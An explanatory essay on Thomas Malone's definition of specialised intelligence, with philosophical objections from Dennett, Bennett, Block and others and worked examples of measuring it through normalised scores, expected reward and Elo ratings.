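# Specialised intelligence: achieving specific goals in a given environment, and how it differs from general intelligence

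## What is specialised intelligence, and where does the definition come from?

Specialised intelligence is the ability to achieve specific goals effectively in a given environment. Thomas W. Malone, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founding director of its Center for Collective Intelligence, put forward this definition in his book *Superminds* (2018). He defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals effectively in different environments. A chess program that beats every human player and does nothing else has a great deal of specialised intelligence and almost no general intelligence. An adult who can cook dinner and learn a new card game has some of both.

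*Superminds* is mainly about groups. Malone defines a "supermind" as a group of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent, such as a company, a market or a democracy. The book therefore needs a definition of intelligence that fits groups, which have no brain of their own.

### The two definitions

*How Human-Computer 'Superminds' Are Redefining the Future of Work* (Malone, 2018) is an MIT Sloan Management Review article adapted from the book. Malone concedes that intelligence is a slippery concept that people define differently, but for his purposes he adopts the broad idea that it involves the ability to achieve goals. Both of his definitions, quoted below from the article, are versions of that idea.

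| | Specialised intelligence | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "the ability to achieve specific goals effectively in a given environment" | "the ability to achieve a wide range of different goals effectively in different environments" |
| Malone's short equivalent | effectiveness | versatility, or adaptability |
| The same thing in a group | group effectiveness | group versatility, or group adaptability |

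A drive to the railway station illustrates the vocabulary. The driver is the *agent*, which can be anything that takes in information and acts, whether a person, an animal, a program or a group. Her *goal* is to catch the 8.15 train. The *environment* is everything outside her that her actions affect and that determines how well they turn out, including the car, the roads and the other drivers. The *performance measure* is the rule an observer uses to score how far she has achieved the goal. One observer might record only whether she caught the train, while another might count the minutes she had to spare, so if she arrives with ten seconds left, the first would give her full marks and the second a poor score.

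"Specific goals" means that someone fixes beforehand which goals count, so the driver's bad French doesn't lower her score. "In a given environment" means that the place and conditions are also fixed. She may do much worse in a country where people drive on the other side of the road, even though she has lost none of the ability she had at home. An agent therefore has specialised intelligence only relative to particular goals and a particular environment.

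"Effectively" is the hardest word in the definition. Malone first explains that an intelligent entity uses everything it knows to pick the action with the best chance of serving its goals. He then restates specialised intelligence "even more simply" as effectiveness, which is not quite the same thing. Suppose the driver picks the best route given what she knows, but a burst water main closes the road and she misses the train. She acted intelligently by Malone's first explanation, even though she was ineffective if we only count trains caught. The two readings will mostly agree over many mornings, because bad luck evens out, but they can differ on a single trial.

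"A wide range" has no numerical threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) adopt a very similar definition of general intelligence and conclude that it has to be a matter of degree. They point out that even the simplest thing that uses information to pursue goals will succeed in some environments, and that no finite thing could succeed at every goal in every environment.

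*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses two drivers to illustrate the difference in range between specialised and general intelligence. Alice has memorised particular routes, while Beth has something more like a mental map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows. Beth spends longer planning, but she drives better everywhere else, and her knowledge would also help her avoid rush-hour traffic or even lay out the streets of another town. Beth is the more general of the two, but the labels always depend on the comparison. Someone who can only drive looks like a specialist next to someone who can also cook and do accounts.

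Malone's explanation of general intelligence also includes a requirement that is missing from his one-sentence definition. He writes that a generally intelligent actor has to be good at *learning* how to do a wide range of tasks, while the definition requires only that the agent achieve the goals. An agent that had a thousand built-in abilities but could learn nothing would arguably meet the definition without fitting the explanation. Malone seems to consider learning necessary, since in an MIT Sloan interview by Kara Baskin, *In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*, he describes general intelligence as the ability "to learn and do many different kinds of things".

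Malone's wording varies slightly. His slides for a 2018 talk, *Superminds*, give both definitions without "effectively". In an interview with Guszcza and Schwartz (2019, *Superminds*) for the consulting firm Deloitte, he speaks of "specific goals in specific situations". The book summary by the commercial abstracting service getAbstract, also titled *Superminds*, uses "effectively" and "in a given environment", as the magazine article does.

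The longer wording is better to work with. Without "effectively", the definition would cover an agent that reaches its goal only occasionally, slowly and wastefully as fully as one that reaches it every time. A situation is also narrower than an environment. The driver's environment includes situations such as dry mornings, icy mornings and mornings with roadworks, and an agent that could cope with only one of them would be too specialised to be useful. Malone probably didn't intend either difference in wording to change the definition's meaning.

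### Watson, the self-driving car and the five-year-old

Malone's favourite example is Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which beat the two all-time champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Cook, in Scientific American, considered this much harder than beating a chess grandmaster, because Watson had to deal with puns, idioms and cultural references. Yet the program that won at *Jeopardy!* could not play tic-tac-toe, much less chess. Malone's source for this, cited in the notes to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, is an August 2016 email from David Ferrucci, who led the team that developed Watson.

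In *cyber human teamwork*, an excerpt from the book, Malone describes how Watson answered a clue asking for the president under whom the United States gave full recognition to Communist China. Some of Watson's thousands of small programs proposed the names of American presidents. Others searched encyclopedias and similar sources for the clue's key terms and proposed more names from the results. Many programs then evaluated different kinds of evidence and "voted" for the most plausible answers. Jimmy Carter, the correct answer, received the highest confidence. This whole process turns a clue in words into a ranked list of answers, and no part of it can take in a board and return a move.

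Tic-tac-toe is far easier than *Jeopardy!*, so difficulty can't explain Watson's failure at it. An agent's level of competence at one task is separate from the range of tasks it is competent at, which is usually called *generality*. In 2011, Watson was extremely competent at *Jeopardy!* but had very little generality.

Self-driving cars are a physical example of the same point. Malone wrote in 2018 that Teslas could "(sort of)" drive themselves but could not pick up a box from a warehouse shelf. He compares both machines with a normal five-year-old, who can talk sensibly about a vast number of topics, walk, pick up oddly shaped objects and recognise when people are happy, sad or angry. The child would lose to Watson at *Jeopardy!* and should not drive, but has a wider range of abilities than either machine.

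Other programs already played tic-tac-toe and other robots already picked up boxes, but Malone argues that this did not make computers taken together versatile enough, because these were all different programs. People wrote each one for its own problem and decided when to run it, so the versatility of the whole collection came from the person choosing among them.

Malone drew these comparisons in 2018 and January 2019, so they describe AI as it was years before chatbots built on large language models reached the public.

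### Earlier definitions

The idea of intelligence as something general is much older in psychology than in computing. In 1994 the Wall Street Journal printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement signed by 52 researchers in the field. The signatories described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, and distinguished it from "a narrow academic skill". Wladawsky-Berger, who reviewed *Superminds* in June 2018, cites the statement when describing the book's first chapter and calls it a very good definition of general intelligence.

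Malone's general intelligence has much in common with the 52 researchers' concept, but he defines it by goals and environments. Their core definition lists things that go on inside a person's mind and mentions neither. It would be hard to apply to a company, because one would first have to decide what it means for a company to comprehend a complex idea. It is easier to judge whether a company achieved its goals. Their definition also excludes narrow competence, so it does not allow for a specialised kind of intelligence.

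AI researchers mostly defined intelligence instead by what an agent gets done. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, and the goal-based ones cluster in its AI section. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". R. R. Gudwin argued in 2000 that one cannot consider how an intelligent system functions without also considering its environment and its goal. The closest definition in the collection to Malone's specialised intelligence is probably J. A. Horst's 2002 definition of "performance intelligence" as a system's successful, goal-achieving performance in a complicated environment.

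Legg and Hutter then looked for what the definitions had in common. They found that intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with its environment, that it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into a one-sentence definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Without the requirement to adapt, this is very nearly Malone's specialised intelligence, though Legg and Hutter had no separate name for it. The notes to Malone's magazine article don't cite them, so the similarity may come from shared ideas rather than direct borrowing.

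Most people in AI would have called a machine like Watson "narrow AI". The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using the phrase by 2005. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he wrote that "we are well into the era of 'narrow AI'", by which he meant AI that performs "a useful and specific function" that once required human intelligence, "at human levels or better". He also expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as engineers refined their methods and combined them into more intricate systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2014 and included animals. He noted that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do and calculators outdo us at arithmetic, but each only in a narrow domain.

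Narrow AI and specialised intelligence are overlapping but different ideas. Narrow AI is a class of machines, which Kurzweil defines by comparison with humans, as performing functions that used to need a person. Specialised intelligence is an ability, and anything that acts can have it to some degree. Malone says, for example, that a spreadsheet often increases its user's specialised intelligence for a task like financial analysis, but it would make no sense to say that it increases the user's "narrow AI". "Narrow" also sounds like a shortcoming. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that people habitually place narrow systems below humans on a single scale of intelligence, even when those systems beat humans at their own task. Malone also rejects the single scale. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that intelligence has many dimensions, and that there may be as many kinds of it as there are species.

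### What Malone changed

Malone's 2018 definitions of specialised and general intelligence drew on existing ideas. His contribution was to write both in the same terms, so that they differ only in how many goals and environments an agent has to handle. By these definitions, an effective specialist is intelligent in the full sense of the word, and we can ask how much of each kind of intelligence any agent has.

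Not everyone would call specialised ability intelligence. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who treats intelligence as the capacity to acquire abilities, argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that ability confined to one domain is more naturally called "skill" or "expertise". He notes that everyday speech uses one word for problem-solving and learning because the two are closely linked in people, but that many computer systems are strong in a limited domain and have little ability to learn. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Wang and Malone would describe Watson in much the same way. But the choice of label also reflects a view about what deserves study, and it would be strange for someone who studies how firms and teams perform to say that a group that does its one job superbly shows no intelligence.

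Both definitions also extend easily from individuals to groups, because neither mentions a mind or a brain. Malone and Woolley (2020), in *Collective Intelligence*, a chapter of the Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence, describe a group as collectively intelligent when its members act together in ways that seem intelligent, and argue that this intelligence can be specialised or general. Other researchers include only the general kind. Gupta (2022), for example, in *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, defines collective intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is Legg and Hutter's definition with a team or an organisation in place of the agent. A surgical team that performed one operation brilliantly but could do nothing else together would have little collective intelligence by Gupta's definition, but plenty of specialised collective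 intelligence by Malone and Woolley's.

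## Who decides what the goal is, and does a thermostat count as intelligent?

Anyone who applies Malone's definition judges an agent by its goals, and so has to say what those goals are. This is easy with a surgical team, because the surgeons will tell you. It is harder with an animal or a machine, and an observer can guess wrong even about people.

### Goals that an observer assigns

In a December 2013 interview, strategy+business' *Thomas Malone on Building Smarter Teams*, Malone gave an example of a wrong guess about someone's goal. A person takes an IQ test on a machine-readable form and colours in the dots to make a nice pattern. She will probably get a low score, but only because she wasn't trying to do what the examiner thought she was. Malone concludes that anyone who evaluates intelligence has to make assumptions about goals, and that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

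This doesn't make intelligence a matter of opinion. The low score accurately measures how well the dots match the answer key. The examiner is wrong only if he infers that she *couldn't* have answered the questions, because an ability concerns what an agent would achieve if it took up the goal. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) includes this condition explicitly: an intelligent agent performs a task successfully when it is motivated to do so and when conditions allow. The examiner could find out what she can do by asking her to sit the test again and try this time.

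We can't ask a clam to pursue a goal, so we have to work out what it wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains how we do this in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways of predicting behaviour. In the *physical stance*, we use a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we ignore the physics and assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how most of us predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. A chess player does this when she expects the computer to leave her knight alone because taking it would lose a rook.

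Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. We can see them only by taking the intentional stance, but we can still be mistaken about them. An observer who assumed that the woman with the IQ form wanted a high score would predict her next dot badly, while one who assumed that she was drawing a diamond would do much better. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University page on Dennett, discusses imaginary Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. If they never thought of us as wanting anything, they would miss objective patterns in our behaviour.

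Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, seems to give the observer a larger role. According to an online summary of his 2020 paper, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, he counts a system as achieving goals if it is more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than mechanisms. Which is more useful depends on the observer. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, in notes on an earlier post by Sutton, gives the example of a thermostat. A resident does best to think of it as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

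Malone's definition is probably compatible with either view. An observer who states the goal and the performance measure has made a claim that other people can check. Two observers who score the same agent on different goals don't contradict each other unless both also claim to know the agent's actual goal. This matters most for groups, whose members may not share the goal that the observer picks.

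### Thermostats and calculators

A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the boiler on or off to keep a room comfortable. It effectively achieves a specific goal in a given environment, as a calculator does with arithmetic. Both seem to meet Malone's definition of specialised intelligence, though few people would call either of them intelligent.

One reply is to accept thermostats as minimal cases of intelligence. Dennett applies the intentional stance to them, and to clams and apple trees. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about his paper, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of arguing over whether it is one. John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) gives a reason not to worry much about borderline cases. McCarthy thought that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that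 it is unfair to demand a definition that settles every conceivable case. Some things still don't qualify even as minimal cases. Barack and Jaegle point out that a rock is not playing tennis extremely badly, because it has no potential to play tennis at all.

By Malone's measure, however, a good thermostat scores higher than Watson if each is judged at its own goal. He equates specialised intelligence with effectiveness, and the thermostat achieves its goal nearly all the time, whereas Watson got some *Jeopardy!* clues wrong. The definition doesn't account for how demanding a goal is, so anyone who wants to rank the thermostat near the bottom has to add another criterion.

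If we also require the task to be hard, we have to say for whom. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, while picking up an oddly shaped toy is easy for people and hard for machines. If "hard" means hard for humans, we measure every agent against one species, which fits badly with Malone's view that there may be as many kinds of intelligence as there are species. The standard would also change over time. Barack and Jaegle describe the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding something, such as strategic game playing, as a hallmark of intelligence once a machine can reliably do it.

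A better test is how many different ways an agent has of reaching its goal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a similar test for deciding when we may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants. In his example from *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a thermostat's switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. That one mechanical rule covers everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants 68 degrees adds nothing. An animal looking for food runs, digs, climbs or keeps still, in response to all sorts of sights, sounds and smells. No single mechanical rule covers all of these actions. All they have in common is that each was a way to get food, and we would miss that pattern if we left the goal out.

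Bennett calls this the "unity condition" and treats it as a matter of degree, with thousands of mechanisms at one end and a single one at the other. Another philosopher, Christopher Peacocke, objected that under this condition a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no real intentions. Bennett accepts that no thought is involved if one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, but says the creature passes his test if many different clues can set off the movement.

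Bennett's test, though not a definition of intelligence, explains why a thermostat seems stupid despite its excellent record. Suppose the boiler breaks down on a cold night. The thermostat closes its switch and nothing happens, whereas a person might shut the window, light a fire or phone an engineer. Malone's one-sentence definition doesn't require this flexibility, but he hints at it in his fuller explanation, where he expects an intelligent entity to use everything it knows to choose an action. Garrido and Lemahieu (2008), in *Collective Intelligence*, include a similar requirement in their definition of intelligence as an ability to attain goals that draws on the solver's responsiveness to the situation and on its previous knowledge and experience. A thermostat responds to its situation but has no experience to draw on.

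### Luck and stored answers

A beginner who moves chess pieces at random could conceivably win a game, but nobody would say she had the ability to win at chess. An ability is what philosophers call a *disposition*, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Barack and Jaegle say that, in the same way, a student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen.

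The claim that an agent can achieve a goal is therefore a claim about many starting conditions, most of which will never occur. This rules out luck, because the random player would lose if she started again from a few dozen other positions. It also rules out a pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam, because he would fail if the teacher changed the numbers. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) goes further and argues that skill at a task is not intelligence, because designers can produce it by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data.

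The philosopher Ned Block described a much harder case in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine never gives a foolish answer, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the thing that produces it.

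Varied starting conditions don't answer Block's objection. He had already assumed that his opponents meant a general *capacity* to respond sensibly to whatever the judge might type. The machine has that capacity because its table covers every opening and every reply.

A more common response is that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation has thirty exchanges and the judge chooses among only twenty possible remarks each time, the table must cover 20³⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁹. Block accepted that the machine was physically impossible but thought this irrelevant, since he was asking what intelligence *is*. Size does matter, however, when judging a real system. If a machine of ordinary size succeeds across an enormous range of conditions, it can't be retrieving every answer from a table and must be working out at least some of them. Varied success is therefore good evidence of intelligent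 processing, though the two aren't the same.

Specialised intelligence is an awkward case here, because a specialist's environment can be small enough for a table to cover. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program could store the best move for each one in a table and never lose. By Malone's definition, nothing could have more specialised intelligence at the game than that table. Chess programs already use stored tables of perfect play for endgames with seven or fewer pieces.

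Some researchers would accept that. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) deliberately ignores how a system does its reasoning, because a zoologist's definition of swimming doesn't help us study submarines. Pei Wang, who prefers to call narrow ability "skill", would disagree, because his definition focuses on systems that have to operate with insufficient knowledge and resources, and a complete table leaves its user nothing to find out. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin's reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how we use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

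Bennett's test does not clearly settle whether the table has goals. A single mechanical rule, "play the stored move", arguably covers all of its behaviour. But the stored moves may have nothing in common except that they avoid losing, which is the sort of pattern that Bennett thought justified talk of goals.

Block's argument therefore succeeds against Malone's definition if the definition is meant to say what makes something intelligent. But Malone mostly needs it to compare how well people, computers and groups get things done. For that purpose, it is reasonable to give full marks at tic-tac-toe to a lookup table that plays it perfectly.

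### The agent and its surroundings

Barack and Jaegle also question whether ability belongs to the agent at all. They adapt a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and wants to walk from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He turns more or less at random and avoids the river, and because the streets form a grid, he eventually gets there. Notto also has Alzheimer's but carries a notebook of directions, so he arrives much sooner. Wotto, who has the same disease, has lost his phone on a hike in the woods. Without a grid to help him, he can't find his way back to his car.

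The disease is the same in all three cases, so the notebook and the street grid must account for the differences. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan, or more generally to an "agent-in-context", rather than to Otto himself. They compare this to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The circuit can light a bulb but no part of it can do so alone, so it would be a mistake to credit the battery with the ability.

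They also raise an objection that they call "profound". A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but that doesn't make carbon dioxide part of the plant. Similarly, Otto might already have the ability and merely need a street grid to use it. They respond by excluding from the agent whatever it needs for every type of task, such as oxygen to breathe, and including what it needs specifically for this type, such as the notebook. But Otto also needs his brain for every type of task, so this rule would exclude it, and they keep it only by presupposing the agent from the start. They admit that their conditions may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

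The argument is convincing as a reason to name the context whenever we describe an ability, but less so as a reason to say that the context shares in *having* the ability. Malone's phrase "in a given environment" already names the context. When the driver on her way to the station struggles abroad, Malone can say that her ability was always relative to the roads at home. Barack and Jaegle would say that the ability belonged to the driver-at-home rather than to the driver alone, but we would expect her to drive badly abroad under either description.

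Barack and Jaegle contribute most on comparisons of intelligence. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with far less effort, although the factory would keep running if he stopped paying attention. Fred would do badly on any modern aptitude test, as would George on a test of the skills Fred lived by. Barack and Jaegle think this makes the two men's intelligence incommensurable. They do allow comparisons in which everyone faces the same task in the same context, and Malone's definition of specialised intelligence needs only comparisons of that kind.

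If every small change made a new context, Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening would be different cases and no comparison would be possible. Barack and Jaegle avoid this with an analogy to fitting a line, *y* = *mx* + *b*, to data, where the slope *m* and the intercept *b* stay fixed while *x* varies. Likewise, only some features of a context can vary without making it a different context, though Barack and Jaegle decline to say which ones.

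### Counting goals and environments

This leaves the observer to decide where one environment stops and the next begins, and the same is true of goals. We could count "win at chess" as one goal, or split it into winning with White, winning with Black, or winning from each of a million middle-game positions. If we split it, a chess program would achieve a very wide range of goals. "Do any office job" is phrased as a single goal, yet it covers keeping accounts, drafting contracts and calming angry customers. With enough freedom in how we count goals, we could describe any specialist as a generalist, and vice versa.

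Agents probably don't have a definite list of goals that we could count. Dennett argues that language often forces us to state our desires more exactly than we have them. In his example, a diner orders some baked beans and the waiter asks, "How many?", but the diner never wanted a particular number. Dennett also doubts that anyone could devise an agreed method of counting beliefs, and goals seem no easier to count.

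Barack and Jaegle consider a formal rule that counts two tasks as different if we can't reduce the mathematical description of one to that of the other. They reject it, partly because theorists can describe the same task in different ways and partly because different tasks can have the same description. For example, suppose two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Mathematically, this is tic-tac-toe played on a magic square, but most people would still need to learn it as a new game.

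They also point out that a test made up of many tasks is itself one task, getting the highest total score. From this and the dependence on context, they infer that the idea of a "truly general" artificial intelligence is incoherent unless "general" is qualified. Malone's definition avoids this objection because it requires only a *wide* range of goals and environments, though it needs to specify how to count them.

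Some comparisons of generality don't depend on how we count tasks. If one program plays chess, and another plays chess equally well and also plays Go, the second is more general. But often neither agent can do everything the other can, as with Watson and the five-year-old. Barack and Jaegle give a numerical example. Agent A scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. If the tests have equal weight, A and B tie at 0.5. If we then split the first test into three parts and give all four resulting tests equal weight, A's average rises to 0.75 and B's stays at 0.5. Neither agent has changed, but the averages differ because the way we divide up the tasks determines how much each one counts.

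By Malone's definitions, specialised and general intelligence differ in degree. A difference in kind would have to come from something his one-sentence definitions leave out, such as the ability to learn. How specialised an agent is also depends on which tasks we list, and the sensible list depends on what we want to know. Barack and Jaegle advise that a test of how an agent would do in a human-like environment should make its tasks and context as close as possible to the ones that matter to people. Watson in 2011 was an extreme specialist on a list like that, but a generalist on a list of *Jeopardy!* categories.

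## How is specialised intelligence measured?

To measure specialised intelligence, an observer fixes the goal, the environment and the performance measure, lets the agent try many times, and compares its results with a baseline, such as a person's results on the same task.

### A robot in two warehouses

Suppose a company wants to know how well a robot picks items out of bins. The goal is to move the requested item to a tray without damaging it. The environment is one warehouse, including its stock, bins and lighting. The performance measure gives 1 point if the right item reaches the tray intact within 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Engineers draw 1,000 requests at random from the warehouse's past orders, and the robot succeeds in 940 of them.

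A success rate of 94% means little until we know how hard the task is. The engineers therefore also test a random policy, in which the robot chooses its movements by chance, and it succeeds 10% of the time. A skilled worker succeeds 98% of the time. A *normalised score* puts the robot on a scale where the random policy gets 0 and the worker gets 1:

(0.94 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) ≈ 0.95

The robot scores about 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the skilled worker's performance. Scores can go above 1 if a robot beats the worker, or below 0 if it does worse than chance.

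Another 1,000 requests would give a slightly different count. If the trials are independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* trials is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 0.0075 here. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the robot's long-run success rate is probably between 92.5% and 95.5%. With only 50 trials, the margin would have been six to seven percentage points instead of one and a half.

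The baselines have sampling errors too. If we knew both exactly, the normalised score would have a margin of about 0.017, but if the worker's 98% came from only 50 picks, the margin would grow to roughly 0.045. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineers had asked for the same 20 products 50 times each, the robot would probably have picked some products successfully nearly every time and others hardly ever, and the engineers would have learned much less from the 1,000 trials than the formula implies.

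The company then moves the robot to a second warehouse, where it succeeds in only 610 of 1,000 trials. The drop of 33 percentage points is about 19 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The first figure was still accurate, but it measured only how well the robot picked the first warehouse's stock in the conditions there, and its margin of error covered only further requests from that warehouse. If the second warehouse sells things in clear plastic bags that the robot's camera has trouble detecting, more trials in the first warehouse would not have revealed the problem.

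The engineers also need new baselines to judge how badly the robot is doing. If the worker still succeeds 98% of the time and the random policy 10%, the robot's normalised score has fallen to 0.58. But if the stock is so awkward that the worker succeeds only 65% of the time and the random policy 5%, the robot's score is 0.93, barely lower than before.

### Expected reward in one environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a mathematical version of this procedure. They borrow its framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's score is

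*V*(π, μ) = **E**(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …)

- π (pi) is the agent's policy. It takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is the environment. It takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards in each cycle, which are numbers from 0 to 1.
- **E** is the expected value, an average over every way the interaction could go, weighted by how probable each one is.
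- *V* is therefore the total reward that this agent can expect in this environment. Legg and Hutter require the rewards to add up to no more than 1, so *V* also lies between 0 and 1.

The goal has no separate symbol because the environment, μ, already determines what earns a reward. If one observer scores the driver only on whether she caught her train and another scores her on how many minutes she had to spare, they are using two different environments in this notation, even though the roads are the same.

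Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal to a dog, or to most machines. They acknowledge that, as a result, an agent may get a low score on a task it could have done because it never discovered what the task was.

They illustrate the framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" has a *V* of 0.5 for a single round. Guessing at random gives 1/3. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads then come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so the player who always guesses "one" does slightly worse than guessing at random. Her policy π is the same, but *V* has fallen because the environment μ has changed.

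The robot's task is even simpler, since each trial has a single reward of 1 or 0. *V* is then the probability of success, which we estimate as 940 out of 1,000. In a small enough environment, we can calculate *V* instead of estimating it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* calls this "white-box analysis" and gives Connect Four as an example. The tic-tac-toe lookup table is another, because we could check every position.

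When agents are compared by their total reward, the result can depend on when counting stops. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Later rewards can be discounted by a fixed percentage per cycle to account for timing. At 5%, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts as only 0.42. Legg and Hutter prefer to build any such preference into the environment's rewards, but someone still has to decide how much a slow start matters.

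*V* can also rank a foolish agent above a sensible one. In another of their examples, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. She gets each note if she says "yes", but she doesn't know that he will shoot her if she says "yes" in the 13th round. A sensible player will have learned by then to say "yes", while a very dim one might say "no" and live. More trials wouldn't help, because the sensible player would be shot every time. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging over many environments, so their measure becomes one of general rather than specialised intelligence.

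### Speed, cost and the choice of human

A success rate leaves out how long the agent took, what it cost and how bad its failures were. Suppose the robot takes 12 seconds per attempt and costs £3 an hour to run, the worker takes 6 seconds and earns £15 an hour, and each failed pick costs 50p to put right.

| | Robot | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94% | 98% |
| Time per success | 12.8 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
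| Running cost per success | 1.1p | 2.6p |
| Cost per success, including failures | 4.3p | 3.6p |

The robot is less than half as fast as the worker but costs less than half as much to run. Once we include the cost of failures, the worker is cheaper. Speed, running cost and cost including failures are all reasonable readings of "effectively" in Malone's definition, so the company has to decide which one it cares about before it can say which picker is better.

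A score against human performance depends on which humans we choose. If the engineers had used a trainee who succeeds 90% of the time, the robot's normalised score would have been 1.05 instead of 0.95, and they could have reported that it beat human performance. Legg and Hutter raise a related objection to scoring machines against a population, as IQ tests score people, because some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others and the population changes whenever the technology improves.

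Many AI researchers don't report a human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 *benchmarks* for large language models, which are fixed sets of test tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Only 32.4% of the articles compared their results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a one-point lead is a real difference.

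### Elo ratings

In chess, a success rate depends on the opponents. A club player who wins 90% of her games against beginners may be weaker than a grandmaster who wins 40% against other grandmasters. The Elo system, named after Arpad Elo, deals with this by giving each player a rating that predicts results. If player A has rating *R*ᴬ and player B has rating *R*ᴮ, then A's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))

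A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, which rises to 0.91 at 400 points.

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between her actual and expected scores. The rating regulations of the World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), set the multiplier at 20 for most established adult players rated below 2400. A player rated 1900 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2100, so if she wins, she gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points.

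Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* tested the Elo formula on about 2.1 million games between strong human players and found it largely accurate. The formula ignores the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points, and doesn't predict how often players draw. Equally rated players drew between 35% and 55% of their games, depending on their strength, and the best chess programs drew as many as 84%. An expected score of 0.5 could therefore describe two players who nearly always draw or two who each win about half their games.

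Elo ratings are also purely relative. FIDE calls the scale "arbitrary", and we could add 1,000 points to everyone's rating without changing any predictions. A rating of 2400 therefore measures how a player compares with others in the same pool, not how close she is to perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) avoids this problem on small boards, where a program that plays perfectly already exists, by setting that program's rating to zero.

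A more serious problem is that a single number can't represent every pattern of results. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give rock, paper, scissors as an example. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors, Elo gives them all the same rating and predicts even chances in every game, even though the winner of each game is certain.

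Lanctot and colleagues also show that ratings depend on who else is in the pool. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the pool contains ten near-copies of B, A and C mostly play those copies, and their ratings predict that A will beat C only about 63% of the time. This could easily happen in AI, where developers often enter several versions of the same model.

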